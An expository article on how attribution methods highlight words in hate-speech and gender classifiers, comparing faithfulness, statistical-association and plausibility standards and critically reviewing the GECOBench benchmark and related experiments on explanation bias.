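A swap test avoids the problem of differing sentences because it changes only the group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) ran one on four current language models with 421 templates and seven groups. The clearest result for women was under-flagging. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In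 a second run, the prompt included a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps shrank only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and these reductions were small enough to be chance.

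## Three standards for calling a highlight wrong

When a classifier that reacts to "gay" flags "I am a gay man", a moderator might well call a highlight on "gay" wrong, since the word is not a reason to remove the comment. A developer who wants to know why the classifier flagged the comment would call the same highlight correct.

Researchers have turned these intuitions into at least three standards. Faithfulness requires highlights to match what the model relied on. The statistical association property requires them to fall only on words that carry information about the label. Plausibility requires them to fall on the words people would give as reasons.

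### Faithfulness to the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. An explanation can be faithful even if the reasoning is bad. If a classifier flags a comment because of "she", a faithful explanation highlights "she", and an explanation that highlights a nearby insult is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

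They also want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users doesn't test faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

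The usual tests remove words instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two measures that are now common:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the text, r is the set of highlighted words and m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class j. High comprehensiveness means this probability drops sharply when the highlighted words are removed. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the highlighted words alone almost reproduce the prediction.

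The toy classifier from the first section scores "woman" and "stupid" together at 1.0, "stupid" alone at 0.6 and "woman" alone at 0.3. Highlighting only "stupid" has a comprehensiveness of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a sufficiency of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Highlighting only "woman" has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.7, so "stupid" is the better highlight on both measures. By these measures, SHAP's highlight on "woman" in "You are a smart woman" was faithful, because no other word mattered much to that classifier.

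Researchers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, removes the top five tokens because its annotators marked about five per post. That is reasonable for posts that average 23 tokens, but it would delete all of "You are a smart woman".

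A deeper problem is that the comprehensiveness of a single word is its occlusion score, so the test favours attribution methods that work by removing words. The test also gives the model broken sentences unlike anything in its training data. For this reason, Dhaini and colleagues add "soft" versions of both measures, which mask part of each token's embedding in proportion to its attribution score.

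*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency across hate speech classifiers. Low sufficiency is the good result, so explanations that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, although the paper calls this a trade-off. Agreement between two removal tests is still weak evidence that either measures faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather grade explanations than pass or fail them, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose some information.

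### The statistical association property

A group around Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe starts from the data instead of the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined an important feature as one with a statistical dependency on the thing to be predicted. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state this as a requirement on attribution methods:

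eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

Here eⱼ is the attribution score of feature xⱼ, and y is the label. The feature and label are dependent if knowing xⱼ changes the probability of some label. An attribution method has the property if it never gives importance to a feature that is independent of the label.

A method can satisfy the property and still leave out an informative word or highlight one that the classifier never uses. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

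Haufe and colleagues base their case for this standard on what people conclude from a highlight. Someone who sees "she" in dark red will probably assume that the word is related to toxicity. That assumption is false if "she" is a suppressor, a feature that helps the model only by correcting another feature. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, even though age alone does not help predict the disease.

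### A suppressor worked through

The same thing can happen with gendered words. Let y be 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, and let g be the number of gendered words, which is independent of y. The classifier receives two features:

x₁ = y + g

x₂ = g

One can think of x₁ as the output of a crude abuse detector that counts gendered words by mistake. The perfect model subtracts them again:

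f = x₁ − x₂ = y

Suppose half the texts are toxic and half contain one gendered word. If a classifier has only x₁, a value of 1 could come from an insult or from "woman", so the classifier is right at most 75 per cent of the time. With only x₂ it is right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, and with both it is always right.

Now take a toxic text with one gendered word, so that x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The gradients are 1 and −1, and input times gradient gives

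x₁: 2 × 1 = 2

x₂: 1 × (−1) = −1

The model is linear, so Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same attribution scores with a baseline of zero. In a harmless text with three gendered words, these scores are 3 and −3. The toxicity score is 0, but a display that ignores signs would colour the gendered feature more strongly than it did in the toxic text.

The −1 is an error under the statistical association property, since g has nothing to do with toxicity, but it is correct under faithfulness, since the model does subtract x₂. A removal test supports the faithfulness view, because setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 0.5, which makes the feature look important.

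In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the formulas for a similar model with random noise. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and the removal test all gave importance to the suppressor. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

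Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example above is 0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Such methods need the data as well as the model.

The proofs cover only a linear model with two features. Wilming and colleagues concede that real suppressors are rarely fully independent of the label, and that the correct score is unclear when they are not.

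The model in the example is not biased. Adding "woman" to a text raises both x₁ and x₂ by one and leaves the prediction unchanged. A swap test would therefore find no effect, and occluding the word itself would give a score of zero. The misleading score appears only because the attribution method changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which no edit to the text could do. Haufe and colleagues warn that high importance for a protected attribute such as sex or race may mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

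### An association that is real but spurious

"Gay" in the Wikipedia comments is the reverse case. Probably more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, so a highlight on it satisfies the statistical association property. If the classifier learned the association, the highlight is also faithful. People would still reject the highlight because the word "gay" does not make a comment abusive.

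*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes confounding as a hidden cause that affects both a feature and the label. Here the hidden cause could be a group of users who attack others and use "gay" as an insult. The word's association with toxicity then doesn't hold where gay people talk about themselves.

A confounder and a suppressor can produce equally strong highlights, but removing them has opposite effects. Removing the model's reliance on "gay", a confounder, would improve its performance on new data, while removing x₂, the suppressor in the worked example, would lower accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. The statistical association property distinguishes a suppressor from a confounder, but not a confounder from a genuine sign of abuse.

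Whether a highlight is wrong on statistical grounds also depends on which population of texts one counts, so anyone who calls it wrong needs to specify the population. Half of the template sentences that Dixon and colleagues wrote were toxic, whichever identity term filled the gap. If a classifier highlighted "gay" in a sentence, that highlight would satisfy the property on Wikipedia comments but violate it on the templates.

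### Plausibility to people

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to mark the words that justify a label and comparing these with the highlights. One common score, token F1, combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that people marked, and recall, the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. Another, the AUPRC, needs no cut-off and is higher when a method ranks marked tokens above the rest.

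The same methods can rank in opposite orders on plausibility and faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues tested a very accurate sentiment classifier on film reviews, with the following results.

| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
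| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with human choices but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness but barely beat random scores at matching human choices. LIME may have scored higher on comprehensiveness partly because it works by removing words, as the metric does.

Mathew and colleagues found a similar split between classifiers. They trained a BERT model and a smaller recurrent network on the labels and the words annotators had marked, then used attention to explain both models. BERT was more accurate (69.8 against 62.9 per cent), and its highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.42 against 0.28). But the recurrent network's highlights were more plausible (token F1 of 0.51 against 0.41).

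Annotators also disagree about which words to mark. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 between annotators' marked words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On average, two annotators both marked only 35% of the words that either of them marked. In one post that attacks supporters of immigration, all three annotators marked "islamic", but only one marked "refugees". A highlight on "refugees" is therefore plausible to only one of the three.

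So highlighting an identity term isn't always wrong by the standard of human judgement. "White" was among the three content words that HateXplain's annotators marked most often in offensive posts. When a post attacks a group, many people treat the group's name as part of the reason for the label.

HateXplain has no marked words for posts that annotators considered normal, since there was nothing to justify. This is a serious gap because most of the disputed highlights are on words like "woman" in harmless sentences that a classifier flagged by mistake. For those sentences, a researcher can say that no highlight would justify the label, but can't compare one highlight with another.

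Haufe and colleagues object to human judgement for another reason. A model may use a real pattern that experts don't know about, and the experts would then reject a correct explanation. They may also accept an incorrect explanation that fits their beliefs and become more confident in those beliefs.

### When gender is part of the label

In misogyny detection, highlighting a gendered word can be right by all three standards. Under the annotation rules in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), a sexist text must refer to women or to supporters of feminism, and it must express negative sentiment against them on the basis of gender. In "I hate women", "women" is the evidence for the first condition and "hate" for the second, so a classifier that ignored "women" could not apply the definition.

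"You are a smart woman" meets only the first of the definition's two conditions. The highlight on "woman" was faithful, but the classifier was wrong to treat one condition as enough. The same highlight in "I hate women" would not reveal this problem, because a good classifier would also rely on that word.

The definition also determines what a swap test can show. Under the 2024 rules, "I hate men" is not sexist, so a classifier should change its answer when "I hate women" becomes "I hate men". The guidelines in *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression* (2020) cover attacks that refer to the victim's gender, man or woman, so under them the answer should stay the same. Both sets of rules require the same answer for men and women when the sentence is harmless, so different answers to compliments are better evidence of bias than different answers to insults.

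### Which standard to use

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two depends on the application. It compares two ways for SHAP to fill in missing features, a model-based one that ignores the remaining features and a data-based one that takes them into account.

In their first test, loan applicants changed the features that SHAP ranked highest, setting each to its average value. Following the model-based ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because the data-based one assigned importance to features that the model didn't use. Their second test used measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. The data-based ranking found more of the 40.

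In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The data-based version of SHAP gave importance to body mass index, which wasn't an input to the model, because it correlates with the other features. Applied to comments, such a method could highlight "she" even if the classifier doesn't use that word. Data-based SHAP also fails the statistical association property, since Haufe and colleagues list it among the methods that can give importance to suppressors.

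Chen and colleagues conclude that most uses of explanations require attributions that are true to the model. Haufe and colleagues reply that knowing which features a model uses rarely answers the question people have. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex still has to find out whether the model exploits that information or cancels it out. In the GECOBench paper, Wilming and colleagues apply the statistical association property to text and score methods by the share of attribution that falls on the correct words. They accept that this is only one goal of explanation.

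Both points hold, and they explain why "wrongly highlighted" has no single meaning. The table applies each standard to four highlights.

| Highlighted word | Faithfulness | Statistical association property | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" in a harmless comment, ignored by the classifier | Wrong | Depends on the data | Wrong |
| A gendered word that acts as a suppressor | Right | Wrong | Usually wrong |
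| "Gay" in a harmless comment, where the classifier relies on it | Right | Right for the Wikipedia comments, wrong for the templates | Wrong |
| "Women" in a misogynous tweet, where the classifier relies on it | Right | Usually right | Usually right |

Only the first row clearly describes an error in the explanation. In the second row, the explanation is accurate but easy to misread. In the third, the explanation is accurate and the classifier is biased, so replacing the attribution method would hide the problem.

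A developer looking for bias should therefore start with faithfulness and then run a swap test on whole sentences, which would show that the suppressor is not a sign of bias but the reliance on "gay" is. Faithfulness also suits a user who wants to know which word to change to get a comment past the filter. The statistical standard suits someone checking a training set for skewed labels, though they could do this without a classifier by counting how often each word appears in toxic and harmless texts. Plausibility matters when a platform has to justify a removal to the person who wrote the comment, but only for highlights that are already faithful, because otherwise the platform would be giving a good reason that played no part in the decision.

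## GECOBench: testing highlights where the right answer is known

Nobody can say for certain which words of a real comment carry information about its toxicity. Wilming and colleagues therefore built GECO, a dataset in which they decided which words carry information about the label. The GECOBench benchmark scores attribution methods on this dataset. The classifier has to predict whether a sentence is in male, female or non-binary form, rather than its toxicity or sentiment.

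### Building the sentences

Wilming and colleagues collected the Wikipedia plot summaries of the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old titles. They wanted old novels because these tend to follow historical gender roles, which could trigger any stereotypes in a model.

Software split more than 5,000 paragraphs into over 19,500 sentences. The researchers kept sentences of at most 30 tokens with a human subject and removed fragments, duplicates and remarks about the author, which left 1,610. They tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4, but it was inconsistent about names and subjects, so four annotators labelled the sentences by hand. They checked every sentence and settled disagreements by discussion.

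GECO contains each sentence in three forms and comes in two versions. In the all-words version, every gendered word changes between forms. In the subject-only version, only words that refer to the grammatical subject change.

| Form | All-words version | Subject-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She touches the heart of her Aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his Uncle. | He touches the heart of his Aunt. |
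| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. | They touch the heart of their Aunt. |

Each version has 4,830 sentences, of which 966 are for testing. The word "heart" appears in all three forms of this sentence, so knowing that it is there doesn't help with the label:

P(female | "heart") = 1/3 = P(female)

"She" does help, because it marks the female form. Under the statistical association property, only the changed words can be correct highlights. "Aunt" is a correct highlight in the all-words version but a wrong one in the subject-only version, because there it appears in all three forms.

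One small flaw in this design is that the verb changes from "touches" to "touch" in the non-binary form, so it also carries some information about the label. Wilming and colleagues nevertheless describe the three forms as identical apart from gender-specific words. Comparing only the male and female forms removes the problem.

Wilming and colleagues checked the dataset's balance by counting how often gendered terms occur together with other words. In the all-words version, male, female and non-binary sentences each account for about 33 per cent of these pairs. In the subject-only version, the shares are 36, 33 and 30 per cent respectively, partly because that version leaves gendered words for other characters unchanged.

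### Mass accuracy and "explanation bias"

The main score is mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on correct words:

mass accuracy = Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

Here hⱼ is 1 if word j is a correct highlight and 0 if it is not. The attribution scores sⱼ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one over the sentence. Wilming and colleagues give the example of four words, of which the first two are correct, so h = (1, 1, 0, 0). If a method returns s = (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1), the mass accuracy is

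0.9 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The score is high even though the method highlighted only one of the two correct words, since only attribution on wrong words lowers it. Wilming and colleagues intended this, because a classifier that uses "she" may not need "her".

Mass accuracies from the two versions of GECO are not directly comparable. Random highlights score, on average, the share of a sentence's words that should be highlighted. For the seven words of "She touches the heart of her Aunt", that share is 3/7 (0.43) in the all-words version and 2/7 (0.29) in the subject-only version. A method can therefore score lower on subject-only sentences even if it is no worse at finding the right words.

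To compare differently trained classifiers, Wilming and colleagues divide by the mass accuracy for a BERT that had no training on GECO:

relative mass accuracy = mass accuracy / mass accuracy for the untouched BERT

If training raised a method's mass accuracy from 0.15 to 0.30, for instance, the relative mass accuracy would be 2. Wilming and colleagues define "explanation bias" through this ratio. Neither formula compares men with women, although the name suggests a difference between them. Anything that moves attribution onto or away from the correct words changes the "explanation bias", even if it has nothing to do with gender.

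### The classifiers

Wilming and colleagues trained four versions of BERT, updating a different set of layers in each. They also trained a small network on GECO alone, with no pre-training. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Classifier | Embedding layer | Attention layers | Final layer | Accuracy, all-words | Accuracy, subject-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched BERT | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 65.2% | 56.6% |
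| BERT, final layer only | Unchanged | Unchanged | New | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT, new embeddings | New | Unchanged | New | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned embeddings | Fine-tuned | Unchanged | New | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned throughout | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | New | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network from scratch | New | New | New | 99.5% | 85.1% |

It isn't clear whether random guessing would be right a third of the time or half the time. The paper describes three labels, but it lists only male and female sentences in the data files, 3,220 in each version of GECO.

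The subject-only task is harder because a sentence can contain people of different genders. In "He takes her to a hospital", the classifier has to work out that "he", not "her", is the subject. The small network's accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across its five runs, so some runs must have been much less accurate than others.

### Which highlights were right

Wilming and colleagues tested eight attribution methods, including the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Gradient SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP that uses gradients.

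They added two baselines. One assigns random scores. The other, which they call Pattern Variant, gives each word its covariance with the label:

sⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, y)

where xⱼ measures how prominent word j is in a sentence and y is the label. This covariance baseline never looks at the classifier, so it gives a word the same score whichever classifier is being explained. It should do very well on GECO, where the link between words and labels is mostly linear, and Wilming and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

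On subject-only sentences, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25, so more than three-quarters of their attribution fell on words that carry no information about the label. Scores on all-words sentences were often above 0.25, partly because those sentences have a larger share of correct words.

For the BERT classifiers, Integrated Gradients was the most consistent method, and LIME and Gradient SHAP were also among the best. None of them reached the covariance baseline. The article shows the shortfall in a chart but doesn't give a figure for it.

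Highlights were considerably better for the small network, where input times gradient performed best and came very close to the covariance baseline. The ranking of methods depended on the classifier, so no method was best overall.

Retraining the embedding layer also helped. On all-words sentences, the two BERT versions with new or fine-tuned embeddings had higher mass accuracy than both the version with only a new final layer and the version fine-tuned throughout, so updating more layers wasn't always better. In the article published in January 2026, Wilming and colleagues report a consistent pattern in relative mass accuracy across both versions of GECO. In an earlier version of the paper, they had found it "hard to see any reliable trend" across the training stages, apart from the advantage of updated embeddings on all-words sentences.

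One sample sentence, labelled female, shows that the highlighted words can differ between classifiers that solve the task equally well. Many methods put most of the attribution on "she", but several gave some to every token, including the full stop. Input times gradient scored "she" highly for the BERT with new embeddings, but gave rather high importance to the name "Bella" for the fully fine-tuned BERT.

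### Does gender bias explain the low scores?

Wilming and colleagues conclude that the gender bias in BERT affects its explanations. BERT learned from texts that associate kitchens with women and cars with men, as in their example "She prepares dinner in the kitchen while he is outside fixing the car". GECO removes this association by keeping words like "kitchen" and "car" the same in every version of a sentence. A classifier trained only on GECO therefore can't learn to link "kitchen" with gender, whereas BERT might still use the link it learned earlier. The small network had better highlights than BERT, and updating BERT's embeddings improved them, so Wilming and colleagues infer that the embeddings contained much of the bias. They also name suppressors as a second possible cause of the low scores, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

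The results show that highlights depend on how a classifier was trained, but it is much less clear that gender bias is the reason. Mass accuracy counts attribution on "kitchen", "the" and the full stop as the same error. If stereotypes caused the errors, the errors should be concentrated on stereotypically gendered words, but the article doesn't report whether they are.

The earlier version of the paper contains more direct evidence. Wilming and colleagues compared the attribution of matching words in the female and male forms, such as "she" and "he", and found statistically significant differences for most methods and training schemes. This gender asymmetry is real, but the differences were largest for methods whose scores varied a lot anyway, and they don't explain why "heart" receives so much attribution.

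The same version also measured how evenly the classifiers treated the two genders, as the average gap between the probabilities they gave the correct label for the male and female forms. On all-words sentences the gap was 1.78 percentage points for the BERT with only a new final layer, 1.60 with new embeddings, 1.07 with fine-tuned embeddings and 0.17 for the BERT fine-tuned throughout. If gender bias had spoiled the highlights, the BERT fine-tuned throughout should have had the best ones, but the two with new or fine-tuned embeddings did better. The small network, supposedly free of gender bias, had a gap of 0.81. The measure is crude, since the gap shrinks whenever a classifier becomes more confident in correct answers, but these results don't support the bias explanation.

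The small network's good highlights may also have a simpler explanation in its size. It has one attention layer, against twelve in the standard small BERT, and its embeddings have 64 numbers per token instead of 768. Input times gradient assumes a constant slope, which is more likely to be roughly true in a small, shallow network. That would explain why this method in particular caught up with the covariance baseline. A fairer comparison would train a full-sized BERT on GECO from random starting values. Dhaini and colleagues later did this with other measures and found gender gaps even without pre-training.

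The gain from updating embeddings may also have an explanation that doesn't involve gender bias. When the attention layers are frozen, the classifier has to learn most of the task by changing the embeddings of words like "she" and "he". These embeddings may then move far from the baseline input, and methods such as Integrated Gradients multiply by that distance. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed between classifiers. Wilming and colleagues used 0.01 for the BERT with fine-tuned embeddings and 0.000005 for the one fine-tuned throughout, choosing each rate separately so that every classifier would be accurate enough. The second rate is 2,000 times smaller, so the embeddings in that classifier may hardly have moved.

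Wilming and colleagues describe the trained classifiers as equally accurate, which is fair for all-words sentences, where the BERT versions range from 98.7 to 99.8 per cent. On subject-only sentences they range from 90.2 to 98.8 per cent, so the weakest made about eight times as many errors as the strongest. In the earlier version of the paper, mass accuracy fell for every method when the evaluation included misclassified sentences. Part of any improvement in mass accuracy on the subject-only task could therefore come from better classification. Better classification can't explain the gain on all-words sentences, where the classifiers were about equally accurate.

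A brain-scan experiment by the same group suggests that pre-training can make highlights less accurate even where stereotypes play no part. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to real scans and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The correct highlights were the lesion pixels. Some networks had been pre-trained on everyday photographs, others on brain scans labelled by the person's sex.

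When Oliveira and colleagues retrained only the first few blocks of layers, every method gave worse highlights for the networks pre-trained on photographs. Among equally accurate networks, those pre-trained on brain scans also had better highlights. They suggest that leftover representations of things like cats and dogs interfere with attribution. BERT learned many things from general text that are irrelevant to the GECO task, and these could interfere with its highlights in the same way.

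### A low score can be a faithful explanation

Suppose that Wilming and colleagues are right and BERT does rely on "kitchen". If 60 per cent of its evidence for the female label comes from "she" and 40 per cent from "kitchen", an explanation that reports this correctly has a mass accuracy of 0.6. A method that puts everything on "she" gets a higher score, a perfect 1.0, even though it hides the classifier's faulty reliance on a stereotype.

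Wilming and colleagues accept part of this. They regard low scores as a sign of bias in the model, and they don't expect any attribution method to score perfectly. But a low score could come from a flaw in the attribution method or from bias in the classifier, and the score alone can't show which. One way to find out would be to delete "kitchen" and check whether the prediction changes, but the article reports no such test.

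GECO's design limits how much of the shortfall can come from explanations that accurately reflect a classifier's bias. A classifier that used only the unchanged words would give every form of a sentence the same label, so it could be right on only one of them. The trained BERT versions were right on nearly all of the all-words sentences, so the changed words must have decided almost every prediction. "Kitchen" could still shift the probability, but where a method puts most of its attribution on unchanged words, the method probably causes some of the error.

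Some highlights on unchanged words may be reasonable. In "He takes her to a hospital", the verb helps to identify the subject, but GECOBench counts a highlight on "takes" as wrong because the word occurs equally often in the male and female forms and doesn't indicate the label by itself. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion ignores interactions between words. This matters more for toxicity, where "woman" might be harmless in most comments but still change the meaning of an insult.

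### The warning about toxicity and sentiment tools

Wilming and colleagues urge caution with sentiment and toxicity tools because attribution methods "might incorrectly highlight some gender-related tokens" due to bias.

Wilming and colleagues' warning about too much attribution on gendered words is sensible, but GECOBench tested for too little. On all-words sentences, the gendered words are the right answer, and a method loses points for highlighting anything else. A method that highlighted every gendered word in every text, and nothing else, would score a perfect 1.0 on these sentences. In a toxicity tool, the same method would produce the highlights they warn about.

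Subject-only sentences come closer to the situation in the warning, because the gendered word "Aunt" carries no information about the label there. Giving "Aunt" a high score would be wrongly highlighting a gendered word in the strict sense. But mass accuracy groups "Aunt" with "heart" and "of", so the published results don't show how often this happened.

Wilming and colleagues acknowledge most of the gap between their task and real applications. They call predicting a sentence's gender an academic problem with no immediate use and say it is difficult to extrapolate from it directly to more complex tasks. They also concede that changing pronouns oversimplifies gender, that others could misuse the dataset to build gender classifiers, and that the benchmark is only a first step. It covers one pre-trained model, BERT, which is very small by current standards.

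In the earlier version of the paper, Wilming and colleagues planned to add a sentiment label to every sentence. The 2026 article no longer mentions this plan and instead proposes a task about which person a pronoun refers to. Sentiment labels would have tested the warning much more directly. If the male and female forms of a sentence had the same sentiment, "she" and "he" would carry no information about the label, so any highlight on them would be an error.

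## Highlights produced by the attribution method itself

GECOBench left open how much of the error comes from the attribution methods. A cleaner test is to explain a classifier trained on random labels, since no word or position in the text carries information about them. If a method still keeps highlighting the same word or position, the cause must be something other than a link between the text and the labels.

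### Classifiers trained on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran this test in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, using artificial texts of 20 tokens. One set mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. Each set had 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, with two labels assigned at random.

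Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each with different random seeds. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. The researchers then applied six methods (the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients times input, LIME and a version of SHAP) and recorded the highest-scoring token in each text. If the methods had no bias, these top highlights would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token.

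Their three bias metrics all use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The standard formula is

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)). The metrics differ in what they compare:

- Bias-cons is the average distance between runs of the same model with different seeds. A high value means that the preference changes from run to run.
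- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's top highlights, pooled over all ten runs, and an even spread.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled highlights and those of the other five methods.

The table shows Bias-agg averaged over the six methods.

| Artificial texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
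| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Highlights depended more on position for BERT and more on the kind of token for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but they compared only two models, and the two tied on position in one of the three sets.

The differences between methods are more striking. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66, while Integrated Gradients scored only 0.16 on the same classifiers. The plain gradient's bias arose mostly because it highlighted the start of the text. By the formula above, a method would score about 0.66 if it put 76 per cent of its top highlights on the first token and spread the rest evenly.

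So the choice of method can decide which position stands out, but this doesn't prove that the gradient was wrong. Even if a classifier has learned nothing useful, its output may be more sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues, who found that language models attend strongly to the first tokens regardless of their meaning. Kamp and colleagues also acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's. Their conclusion that the bias probably comes from the method and not the model therefore goes further than the experiment allows.

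They also asked whether an explanation that differs from all the others is more likely to be biased. The method with the highest Bias-attr also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations of model and dataset for position, and in four of the six for words. Arithmetic partly explains this, because a method far from an even spread is also far from the other methods if those are close to even.

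Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the bias in the gradient attributions. Both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing.

"She" and "he" often open English sentences, so a method that favours the first token would highlight them more often than later words. Kamp and colleagues didn't test gendered words, but a developer could check for this by putting a neutral word such as "yesterday" at the start of the sentence and seeing whether the highlight moves to it.

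### Texts with nothing to highlight

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues gave the models a task they could learn, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, arranged in all six possible orders. Both models were almost always right, with F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's top highlights fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT showed this tendency less overall.

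In non-causal texts, the methods also highlighted more punctuation and function words, which are grammatical words like "the" and "of". Causal texts contain signals such as "because", but no particular word makes a text non-causal. Similarly, a harmless comment usually contains no word that makes it harmless. Pronouns are function words too, so a method could highlight "she" merely because no other word stands out.

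Software that rescales the scores within each text makes this worse. Suppose "she" has a score of 0.004, which corresponds to a change of only 0.4 percentage points in the classifier's output, and the other four words of a comment have 0.00025 each. Rescaling the scores to add up to one raises the score for "she" to 0.8, about as high as SHAP's score for "woman" in "You are a smart woman".

### The same picture with differently trained classifiers

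Conversely, Clark and colleagues varied what the classifier had learned and kept the test inputs the same. They used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark to some. In the first training set, the watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it was on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third it was absent.

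We know the classifier trained on the first set used the watermark because its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A method that shows what a classifier has learned should therefore have given the watermark much more importance for this classifier than for the one trained on the second set.

Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 for pictures with a watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it, regardless of which training set the classifier had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to the label or evenly distributed in the training set explained at most 3 per cent.

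When all three training sets were included, the choice of set explained between 8 and 31 per cent of the variation, mainly because the watermark received the most importance in classifiers trained without it. Some of that importance may be faithful, since the AUC of these classifiers fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. The importance may also be faithful for classifiers trained on the second set, which could have used the watermarked pixels to cancel the watermark out, as with a suppressor.

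A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence against the methods. Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new classifiers. The pictures looked the same, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. But for two of the five methods, including Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, in all three training conditions.

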